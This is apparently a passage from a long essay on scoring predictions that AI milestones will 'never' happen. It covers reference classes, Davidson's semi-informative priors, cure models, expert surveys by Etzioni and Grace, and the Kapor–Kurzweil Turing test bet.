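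| Reference class | Cases | Chance that the robot arrives within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Denials by experts | The fourteen famous denials | 30% |
| Goals of organized research | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 17% |
| Open problems | Conjectures on Wikipedia, at the old rate | 6% |
| Earlier AI milestones | Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication | 39% |

The first figure comes from the Kaplan–Meier calculation for the fourteen denials, which has 70% still standing after ten years. The second assumes that the chance of arrival was the same every year. Since 45% of the innovations arrived within 33 years and 55% did not, the share arriving within ten years is 1 − 0.55^(10/33), or 17%. The same calculation gives 39% for computing, where 80% arrived within 33 years.

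The highest estimate is more than six times the lowest, though none of the estimates uses evidence about robots themselves. A research director who should prepare when the chance is above 10% would prepare under three of the reference classes and save the money under the fourth.

Each class also has its own problems. The famous denials break the rule. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they considered very likely, so their list probably includes easier things than a skeptic would bother to deny, which makes 17% and 39% too high. Their computing forecasts are also a rough substitute for AI milestones, since they include things like satellite broadcasts to homes. A list of famous AI victories, such as chess and Go, would be worse, since those games are famous as milestones because machines won.

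The 6% estimate might be far too low if researchers now solve open problems in robotics as fast as those in mathematics. At ten times the old rate, the estimate would be 45%. But if Marcus is right that robotics has nothing like Lean to check answers, the proofs of 2026 are a much weaker reason to raise the estimate for a claim about robots than for one about mathematics.

### Choosing a class or averaging several

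A scorer should first drop any class that breaks the rule, which removes the famous denials, and then ask what obstacles remain. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes lots of work and money, from "insight", which takes an idea nobody has had yet. They argue that people are fairly good at predicting grind and bad at predicting insight. If better motors and more data would be enough to match a crow, the computing forecasts are the better comparison, because they succeeded where steady trends continued. The open problems are the better comparison if matching a crow takes a new idea.

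Often nobody knows which reference class applies, and then it makes sense to take a weighted average. A skeptic who is 70% sure that the robot needs a new idea would calculate 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 39%, or about 16%. An optimist who is only 30% sure would get 29%. They still disagree, but they now know what they disagree about, and both estimates are above the director's 10%. Tom Davidson also weighted several reference classes when he estimated the chance of AGI for Open Philanthropy.

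The computing forecasts imply a half-life of about 14 years and the conjectures imply one of 117. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should average the probabilities, not the half-lives. That gives a 22% chance within ten years, whereas averaging the half-lives gives about 66 years, which matches neither case and implies only a 10% chance.

Averaging still requires judgment, since anyone can change the result by adding another class. This can happen by accident when classes overlap. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts are part of their list of 100 innovations, so giving both lists equal weight counts the computing forecasts twice. A forecaster should therefore choose the classes and weights before calculating anything, and publish each class's estimate next to the average so that readers know if the estimates run from 6% to 39%.

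## What years without success say about never

A reference class gives a forecaster only a starting estimate, which should change as the years pass. AI became a research field in 1956, at a conference at Dartmouth College, and by the end of 2020 people had worked on it for 64 years without building AGI. That record is evidence that they never will, but its strength depends on how soon anyone should have expected success.

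### How to update on failure

Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability *p* that success will never come. If it never will, an unbroken record of failure is certain. If it will come eventually, it might have come already, so let *S* be the chance that there would still have been no success by now. Before the work starts, the chance of "never" is *p*, and the chance of "eventually, but not yet" is (1 − *p*)*S*. Once the failures have happened, these are the only two possibilities left, so

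new probability of never = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*)

Someone looking for lost keys can use the same formula. If they start out 20% sure that the keys aren't in the house, and have searched the places where 90% of keys lost at home would be, then *S* is 0.1 and their confidence rises to 71%. If they have searched places where only 10% would be, it rises to 22%.

Failure multiplies the odds of "never" by 1/*S*. Since *S* can't be more than 1, failure alone can't make "never" less likely. It also can't change the estimate of an optimist who starts by giving "never" a probability of 0%.

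### Laplace's rule and Davidson's alternative

Working out *S* for AGI requires a view of how soon AGI should have arrived. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, describes a hypothetical person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year they learn only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. The report considers what they should believe in 2021.

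A traditional answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at the start it considers every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of failing in all of the first *n* years is therefore

*S* = 1/2 × 2/3 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1)

Davidson rejects this rule because it is far too optimistic about the early years. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, since using months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

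His alternative has two main settings. The *first-trial probability*, 1/*N*, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of *virtual successes*, *v*, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that estimate, as if they had already seen *v* successes in *v* × *N* imaginary trials. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 50 years without success, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought ten made forecasters change their estimates too little and a tenth made them change their estimates too much, so he preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With one virtual success, *S* is (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *n*). Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2.

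### The same 64 years, two conclusions

Suppose two forecasters both start with a 20% probability of never. One uses Laplace's rule, so *S* is 1/65 after 64 failed years, and never rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/65) = 94%

The other uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 with one virtual success. For this forecaster *S* is 99/163, or about 61%, and never rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 99/163) = 29%

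(An online discussion of the report gives 92% for the Laplace case. The formula produces 92% from a starting probability of 15%, or from 45 failed years, so one of the inputs was probably wrong.)

The table adds other first-trial probabilities, all with one virtual success and a 20% starting probability of "never". The last two columns are Davidson's results, except in the Laplace row.

| First-trial probability | *S* after 64 years | Probability of never in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
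|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 21% | 1.2% |

The top and bottom rows give almost the same chance of AGI by 2036, for opposite reasons. The Laplace forecaster expected AGI almost at once and now thinks it will probably never come. The forecaster in the bottom row always expected it to take centuries, and 64 years of failure have barely changed that view.

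The 94% also depends on the Laplace forecaster's assumption about how hard success would be if it were possible. When something you expected within a few years hasn't happened after 64, it may be impossible, but you may also have badly underestimated its difficulty. If the forecaster had allowed for this by initially giving 20% to never, 40% to Laplace's rule and 40% to the rule that starts at 1/100, then after 64 failures the probability of never would be 45% and that of Laplace's rule 1%. Most of the jump to 94% therefore came from leaving out the possibility that success was much harder than expected.

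The fact that researchers have been trying since 1956 is a weak argument for "never" unless the person making it can explain why they should have succeeded by now. The argument works best against optimists who promised AGI within a few years.

### Where the numbers come from

Davidson based his first-trial probability on four reference classes:

| Reference class | What he took from it | First-trial probability |
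|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tried to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If each were likely to arrive soon, the world would change implausibly fast | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
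| Notable mathematical conjectures | The data behind the 117-year half-life | About 1/170 |

He considered all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He started with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible in his central and optimistic forecasts, and 20% in his pessimistic one. He chose these probabilities by intuition, though he noted that the human brain shows general intelligence is possible and that most experts think AGI is feasible. After also accounting for growth in computation and in the number of researchers, he reached a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

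Davidson's weight on "impossible" isn't quite the probability that AGI will never arrive. A footnote explains that he raised it to allow for the view that AGI is possible but needs so many separate advances that a century of work would almost certainly fail. Including this strong form of "not soon" does no harm in a forecast for 2036, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether AGI will ever arrive. The weight also leaves out the possibility that AGI never arrives because people stop trying to build it, even though they could. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout, and this footnote is a good example of the problem.

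The research group Epoch AI points out in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that article objected more fundamentally that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. This is a fair complaint about the model, since a year of research, such as 1957, is not a single attempt at AGI that either succeeds or fails. But the updating formula requires only *S*, not trials, and anyone who can say how likely they thought AGI was by 2020 can supply *S*.

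Which years should count is also debatable. Failures from before researchers had adequate computers are weak evidence about whether AGI is possible. Davidson considers starting the count in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. With only 20 failed years and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the probability of never rises only from 20% to 23%. When he counted increases in computation instead of years, it ranged from 22% to 50%, depending mainly on how much a forecaster expected from the computation that developers had already used.

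### Patients who never relapse

AGI is a single case, but a scorer may have hundreds of old predictions that machines would never do something. Some of those predictions have failed and others are still open. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a treatment cures some patients and only delays the disease in others. They use *cure models*, which assume that a share *p* of patients will never relapse:

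share without a relapse at time *t* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*S*(*t*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the share of uncured patients who haven't relapsed yet. It falls toward zero, so the whole curve levels off at *p*.

The right-hand side is the denominator of the updating formula, so dividing *p* by it gives the chance that a patient who is still well at time *t* is cured. *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) describes one definition of "time to cure" as the point at which this chance reaches 95%. By that standard, the Laplace forecaster could declare in 2031, after 75 failed years, that AGI will never arrive. The forecaster who started at 1/100 would have to wait 7,425 years.

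If 30 of 100 patients are cured, and half of the uncured patients who are still well relapse every two years, 65 patients are still well after two years. A doctor who counted them all as cured at that point would report more than double the true number. After ten years, about 32 are still well, and nearly all of them are cured.

The doctor in this example can trust the later count because few relapses are left to come. The formal version is the *sufficient follow-up condition*:

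τ(relapse) ≤ τ(follow-up)

The left side is the latest time at which an uncured patient could relapse, and the right side is the longest time for which the study could observe anyone. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the condition fails, the data can't show whether a patient who is still well at the end is cured or will relapse later. If 40% of patients are well when a study ends, all of them could be cured, or all could relapse the following year. The observations up to that point would be the same in both cases, just as "never" and "later" get the same score at a fixed horizon.

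Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a leukemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years. The full curve ends in a long flat stretch, with no deaths, relapses or failed treatments for more than a year. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling. They also cite a study of six cancer trials in which early estimates from cure models sometimes differed substantially from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

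A flat stretch in a survival curve isn't proof of a cure either. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, warn that judging one by eye can lead researchers to overestimate the cured share. They consider the strict condition for sufficient follow-up unrealistic, because it requires a date after which relapse is impossible, and some cancers occasionally return after 20 years. They propose calling it sufficient when only a small share of uncured patients, such as 1%, would relapse after the study ends. Their test still assumes that late relapses become steadily less frequent.

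This assumption is much harder to defend for technology. In the earlier table, the share of famous denials still standing levels off at 23% after 67 years. That figure is a weak estimate of how many such denials are true forever, because only three cases support the flat stretch. Well-tested laws of physics rule out two of them, and hardly anyone is trying to build the third, a nuclear-powered bomber.

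A new method can also solve many old problems at once, as AI did with mathematical conjectures in 2026. Someone who had seen a flat stretch before then might have concluded that the remaining conjectures were beyond reach, when mathematicians only lacked a new method. Cancer patients, by contrast, don't usually relapse together because of a single shared cause.

A cure model wouldn't settle individual cases even with enough follow-up. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that it describes the proportions in a population and isn't a tool for classifying each patient. A scorer who learned that 30% of "never" predictions are true still wouldn't know whether the one about AGI is among them.

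### What progress adds

Counting only failures leaves out what researchers achieved in the meantime. If 2026 ends without AGI, the forecaster who started at 1/100 will add six more failures to the count, and the probability of "never" will rise from 29% to 30%. GPT-3 was a leading language model when those six years began, and Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before they ended. The formula would give the same 30% if researchers had made no progress in those years.

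Davidson's method leaves out evidence about how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching. He lists this as a weakness and says that for some people, such evidence is the most important kind. He left it out deliberately to give people a starting point they could adjust. That is reasonable, but it means that nobody should quote the result as a final probability of never.

To include progress, a forecaster can multiply the odds of never by one more number:

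*R* = chance of seeing this progress if AGI will never come / chance of seeing it if AGI is still to come

For the forecaster at 29%, the odds of never are about 0.41 to 1. If the progress was half as likely in a world where AGI never comes, *R* is 0.5. The odds then fall to 0.21 to 1, and the probability of never falls to 17%.

The value of *R* depends on why the forecaster believed "never". Suppose half of that belief came from an argument that machines can't solve problems unlike those in their training material, and the other half from arguments unrelated to this ability. If a machine then solves such a problem, it refutes the first argument but doesn't affect the others. If the success was certain unless the first argument was right, *R* is 0.5. AlphaGo's victory at Go, by contrast, should have had little effect on anyone who shared Landgrebe and Smith's view, which allows for success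 at closed games. *R* can also be greater than 1. If a skeptic names a task at which present methods will stall, and they do stall despite a serious effort, the skeptic's argument becomes more believable.

Progress usually says more about "soon" than about "ever". Davidson has a version of his model in which AGI requires several independent goals, such as planning and good memory, and each goal has its own chance of success. Suppose there are three goals, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success, and researchers have pursued them all for 64 years. Suppose also that at the start there was a 20% chance that at least one was impossible, which means 7.2% for each. The results depend on how many goals are still unmet:

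| Goals still unmet | Probability of never | Chance of AGI in the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 30% | 0.05% |
| Two | 21% | 0.6% |
| One | 11% | 7.9% |

Meeting two of the goals makes AGI within 16 years about 160 times as likely, but only cuts the probability of "never" to a little over a third of its earlier value, because the remaining goal might still be impossible. A skeptic can therefore accept that AI has made enormous progress and still give "never" a substantial probability, but would find it much harder to stay as confident in "not soon".

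The 11% is probably too high, because the model treats the goals as unrelated. Davidson points out that if AGI needed 1,000 goals and researchers had met 997 of them, the model would still assign the last three the same difficulty as if researchers had failed at all the others. In practice, one method often helps with many goals. Language models learned to hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems with much the same kind of network, so success at some of these tasks was a reason to expect success at others. A forecaster who allows for this should further lower the probability of never and raise the probability of AGI soon.

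Looking at what AI can do may also make a forecaster more skeptical about the near future. In 2021 Davidson wrote that AI wasn't close to matching people at running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. He calculated that if this was enough to rule out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. The adjustment was sensible then, but a forecaster has to revisit it when AI's abilities change. AI has since produced important mathematical results, so its shortcomings in research are no longer as good a reason for saying "not soon".

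## How questions, definitions and excuses blur never with later

Surveys are a common source for what experts believe about AI, and the answers on offer can merge "never" with "not soon" before anyone scores a forecast. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the AAAI, the society whose later survey found that 76% doubted scaling would yield AGI. He took the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows replied:

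| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". No fellow had chosen those words, and the total combines people who expected superintelligence in the 2040s with people who ruled it out forever. The bioethics news site BioEdge then reported that about 25% thought superintelligence would never happen and 92% thought it was beyond the foreseeable horizon. A reader could easily miss that most of the 92% expected it to happen eventually.

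The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Their 75% combines the six fellows who said 10–25 years with the 54 who said later, so the same 54 people make up most of both their total and the headline's. Russell, one of the 54, was surprised to find his answer of "more than 25 years" used as evidence that he saw no threat. He and Dafoe pointed out that nobody dismisses climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

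"Inevitable" also overstates the result. Each fellow could tick only one box, so someone who gave superintelligence a 60% chance of ever arriving would probably have ticked a date, and their answer would not have shown the 40% chance they gave to never. Both headline figures, like the 76%, are shares of people, not probabilities.

Etzioni replied on November 2, 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote of their remaining differences that "time will tell". He didn't address the 75%. Nothing that happens before March 2041 can show which of his two groups of skeptics was right, because all 74 were wrong if superintelligence arrives by then, and none will have been proven wrong if it doesn't.

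### Surveys with a box for never

Etzioni at least let people say "never", and Müller and Bostrom (2016) did too in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, and could tick "never" in place of any of them.

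Two people ticked "never" for the 10% chance, seven for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. These answers are more informative than Etzioni's, because someone whose probability never reaches 90% must give more than a 10% chance to the event never happening. If everybody answered consistently, 142 people gave "never" a probability of 10% or less, 21 gave it between 10% and 50%, five gave it between 50% and 90%, and two gave it more than 90%. Most of those who ticked "never" were therefore expressing doubt rather than claiming that the event was impossible.

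Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Their best-known result, that the median expert saw a 90% chance by 2075, covers only the 142 people who named a year. Ranking the "never" answers last would let the median include them. With all 28 included, the median would move to the year by which about 60% of the 142 put the chance at 90%, which is later than 2075 unless many of them named that year.

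Another of their questions seems to show much stronger doubt. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But at most seven of them ticked "never" for the 50% chance, so unless the rest skipped that question, they also named a year by which the machine was as likely as not. Perhaps they meant that none of the listed methods would help. A scorer who used only the answer about methods would count about 30 people as believing in "never", although at most seven gave it as the more likely outcome when asked for dates.

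Müller and Bostrom also published votes from a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. When organizers asked for the earliest that machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 of 123 voters (41%) said never, and another 50 said more than 50 years. They also asked that day when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said never. Thirteen fewer people voted on the second question, but even if all 13 had said never, the total would have been 28, compared with 50 on the first.

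The likely explanation is the phrase "every other aspect". Someone who thinks a machine could reason like a person but never feel anything would say "never" to the first question and give a date for the second. The share of experts who say "never" therefore means little without the wording of the question:

| Poll | What "never" was an answer to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 2006 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
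| Dartmouth, 2006 | Understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought | 14% |
| Müller and Bostrom | A 90% chance of machines doing most professions | 16.5% |
| Müller and Bostrom | A 50% chance of the same | 4.1% |
| Etzioni | Superintelligence | 25% |

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The wording of a question can move forecast dates just as far. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

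An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace explains in *FAQ* that people were assigned their questions at random, so differences between the two groups don't explain the gap in their answers. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it but suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said to ignore adoption.

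A smaller change, in how the survey asked for estimates, also affected the answers. Half of the respondents got fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half got probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers reached a 50% probability after 34 years and the second group's after 17.

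AI researchers can sound optimistic or skeptical depending on whether someone quotes their date for tasks (2047) or for occupations (2116). Neither date deserves much trust alone. The change between surveys is better evidence, because Grace kept the questions almost identical from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years, so researchers became less skeptical about timing under both wordings.

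### Curves that always reach 100%

We can't tell from the survey whether they also became less inclined to say "never". Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a full probability curve by fitting a *gamma distribution*, a flexible two-parameter curve often used for waiting times, and then averaged the curves. Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, and so does any average of them, so the result leaves no probability for "never".

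Suppose Amina and Tomas both give a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50. Amina thinks the chance will keep growing at the same rate. Tomas thinks that if nobody has succeeded in 50 years, nobody ever will, so he gives "never" 59%. One gamma curve passes through all three of their answers:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 0.9^(*t*/10)

It reaches 50% after about 66 years and 88% after 200, which describes Amina's view correctly. Tomas has no 50% date, but the survey would record one for him.

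The fitted curve causes no problem at the dates people were asked about, so a scorer could still use it for a horizon of 20 or 50 years. But at later dates such as 2116, which was 93 years away, the curve for anyone who gave probabilities only up to 50 years ahead depends on the shape that Grace and colleagues chose to fit. In the fixed-probabilities version, a person who gives "never" a 20% chance has no number of years to enter for 90%, because they think the probability will never get that high.

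### Flying cars without wheels

A clear forecast can also become vague when something arrives that resembles the predicted event. Rodney Brooks added a label for such cases, "hemming and hawing", to his scorecard in early 2025. He uses it when people are happy with what a company delivered but it isn't what the company had promised.

Brooks's first example is the driverless taxi, which companies had said would drive itself. He counts three groups of people who help Waymo's cars. Customer agents deal with problems that passengers report. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to stop trying to turn right. Gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

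Flying cars are his second example. Brooks says that in 2018 he meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. People now use the name for electric helicopters with several rotors and no wheels. He predicted that no US resident, however rich, would be able to buy a flying car before 2036. In March 2026 the head of a company that makes a single-seat version told him it had sold six, at $4 million each. His prediction failed ten years early if that machine counts as a flying car and the company will sell one to any American who can pay, but it still stands if a flying car must have wheels.

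Brooks is right about what most people used to mean by the term, and an optimist who promised flying cars shouldn't get credit for a small helicopter. But he is judging his own prediction, and he applied the stricter meaning after seeing the product. If a skeptic can always find a new shortcoming, no event could make a prediction of "not before 2036" false. Despite its date, the prediction then has the main drawback of an impossibility claim with no agreed test.

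A scorer can grade the prediction under both meanings and publish both results. Brooks's prediction about flying cars would then probably be a miss in the loose sense and still open in the strict sense, and readers could decide which sense they care about.

People sometimes have good reasons to change a definition. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how little attention the press paid when GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, passed a Turing test in 2025. Perhaps people had realized by then that imitating a person in conversation requires less intelligence than they once thought. That would justify a harder test for the next forecast, but it doesn't change the result of a forecast about the old test.

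### A bet with written rules

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to prevent this kind of argument by making a bet. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to the winner's chosen charity, according to *Bet 1* (2002), the entry on the website that hosts the wager.

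Turing had left most of the details of his test open, so the two men agreed on rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each hold typed conversations with one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

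Kapor and Kurzweil each name one member of a three-person committee that picks the judges and runs the test, and those two members choose the third. The rules define "human" so that nobody can win by testing a computer against people with brain implants. The two men can change the rules only if they turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't state how many the computer has to pass. This could matter because even a computer that nobody could tell from a person might rank below two of the people by chance. "Turing's intent" is also broad enough that a determined loser could argue about it. Still, the rules leave far less room for dispute than the term "flying car" does.

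They have already been useful. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil found its conversation poor and didn't claim victory, though he had the most to gain. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

The newest claim is much stronger. In a study published in 2026, almost 500 people each chatted with a person and a language model at the same time, then had to pick the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that they picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when researchers had told it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time without that instruction. The conversations lasted five minutes, or 15 in a repeat of the experiment, which is long enough for Turing's game, but the bet requires two hours with each judge.

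A machine can therefore have passed a Turing test without Kapor having lost the bet. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only various tests like it, and that a friendly chat is much easier to pass than a long interrogation by an expert. The bet is still open. On Metaculus, 525 people have answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and together they give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

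The bet depends only on timing. If a computer first passes the Turing test in January 2030, Kapor wins, even though Kurzweil missed by just a month.

### Wrong only on timing

Forecasters who haven't agreed to such rules often make that argument. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades and asked those whose confident predictions had failed what had gone wrong. According to his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, some said that the event had nearly happened, or that a shock nobody could have foreseen had prevented it. Others said that only their timing was off and the event would still happen. Experts whose predictions had come true were less interested in such excuses, which suggests that people use them mainly to protect a belief.

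The excuse that a prediction was wrong only about timing is sometimes true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that in 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. If Deep Blue's victory over the champion counts, they were 29 years late but right that it would happen, and anyone who had said "never" in 1958 would have been wrong.

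The score doesn't always favor them, however. Treat Simon and Newell as certain of 1968, and use the cut-off CRPS, which charges one point for each year in which a forecaster was certain of the wrong answer:

| Horizon | Simon and Newell: 1968 | A skeptic: never |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 29 | 11 |
| 2026 | 29 | 29 |
| 2058 | 29 | 61 |

Over the first 50 years, the skeptic's predictions were much more accurate than the optimists', although the skeptic was wrong about what would ever happen and the optimists were wrong only about when. The skeptic was therefore the better guide for planning in those decades. The optimists' predictions are more accurate only at horizons beyond 2026.

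Simon can't use the same defense for his 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The deadline passed in 1985, and machines still can't. He may have been wrong only about the timing, but nobody can know that until machines can do all that work. Until then, excusing him on timing means predicting that they eventually will, and that new prediction needs its own date.

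A scorer should decide in advance how late an event can arrive before the forecast counts as wrong. Mullins's study of old forecasts allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, which would have given Simon and Newell three years of leeway. Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it stops people from calling 29 years "a little late".

A missed date should also change what the forecaster believes. Suppose an optimist gives "never" a 5% chance, and thinks that if the event is ever going to happen, there is a 90% chance that it will happen before a certain deadline. When the deadline passes without it, the formula for updating on failure raises "never" to

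0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 34%

If the optimist decides instead that the problem was harder than it looked, they should move the date much later. Someone who keeps moving the date back by two years has learned very little from being wrong.

Skeptics should face the same rules. Piet Hut thought a computer might need 100 years or more to win at Go, and one won after 19. He could fairly answer that he never called it impossible, but his estimate was still far too late, just as Simon and Newell's was far too early. If he had forecasts about other games, he should have made those dates earlier too.

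A skeptic who said "never" can't claim to have been wrong only about timing, because the prediction gave no date. Saying "I only meant that it wouldn't happen soon" after the result is known replaces a claim about impossibility with one about timing. The scorer should hold the skeptic to the original words unless there is evidence from the time that they meant something weaker, as there was for Rutherford's calculation about protons.

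Skeptics also make predictions, such as a crash in AI funding. If the crash doesn't come, "it's only a matter of time" is no better an excuse for them than for someone who promised AGI by 2025.

### A model question

A better question would keep the date, the probability of never and the method apart from the start. Brooks predicted when robots would be able to get around "just about any US home", and he gave separate dates for a laboratory demonstration, an expensive product and an affordable one. A survey could turn the last of these into the following question:

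1. **Event.** A robot on sale to the US public for under $20,000 reaches a named room within ten minutes in at least 45 of 50 homes that it has never entered. It gets no human help, in person or remotely. Three judges, named before anyone makes a forecast, draw the homes at random from volunteers' homes with stairs and with people living in them.
2. **Dates.** What is the probability that this happens by the end of 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2046?
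3. **Later or never.** Divide the rest of your probability between "after 2046" and "never". "Never" includes cases in which people stop trying or governments ban such robots.
4. **Impossibility.** How much of your "never" is there because you think no robot could do this by any method?
5. **Method.** If it happens by the end of 2046, what is the probability that a language model, or a system made by training one further, directs the first robot to do it?
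6. **Disputes.** If the judges agree unanimously that the test can't be run as written, they cancel the question. They can't replace the test with an easier or harder one. A robot that succeeds with remote help goes on record as a separate event.

Asking about fixed years works better here than asking about fixed probabilities because everyone can answer, including people who are sure of "never". Fixed years may also produce later dates, as they did for Grace and colleagues, who don't know which form is more accurate. Anyone who repeats the survey should therefore use the same form.

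Suppose a roboticist answers 3%, 8%, 25% and 45% for the four dates, 30% for "after 2046" and 25% for "never", including 5 points for impossibility. If a survey like Etzioni's offered only four options (the next 10 years, 10–20 years, more than 20 years and never), the roboticist would choose the third, because it has the highest probability and contains the median. A headline could then count this person among those who think such robots are "beyond the foreseeable horizon", even though they see a 25% chance within ten years.

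A scorer can grade the answers for the four dates as each date passes, and the forecast about method if a robot succeeds in time. The scorer would record the answers about "later", "never" and impossibility but not score them.

This question takes more thought than ticking a single box, and some people won't bother to answer it. Etzioni got answers from 41% of the people he contacted with one multiple-choice question, while Grace's much longer survey got answers from 15%, even though respondents were paid. The two groups differed in other ways, so length may not be the main reason for the gap. Losing some respondents would still be worthwhile, because more ticks in Etzioni's third box could not have shown how much probability those fellows gave to "never".

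## How skeptical forecasts about AI have scored since 2016

Hardly any forecast about AI separates the date, the method and the probability that the event never happens as clearly as the question about household robots does, so a scorer has to accept less precise forecasts. A reasonable rule is to include a forecast only if we know who made it and when, and it gives either a probability or a clear deadline. The rule should apply equally to skeptics and optimists.

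The scoring excludes some statements that resemble failed forecasts. In July 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not", in a post quoted by Willison (2025). The proof came 16 months later, but Litt gave no date or probability, and things that aren't clearly on the horizon sometimes happen anyway. The night before the news broke, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away, but this is excluded because it was an anonymous question rather than a forecast.

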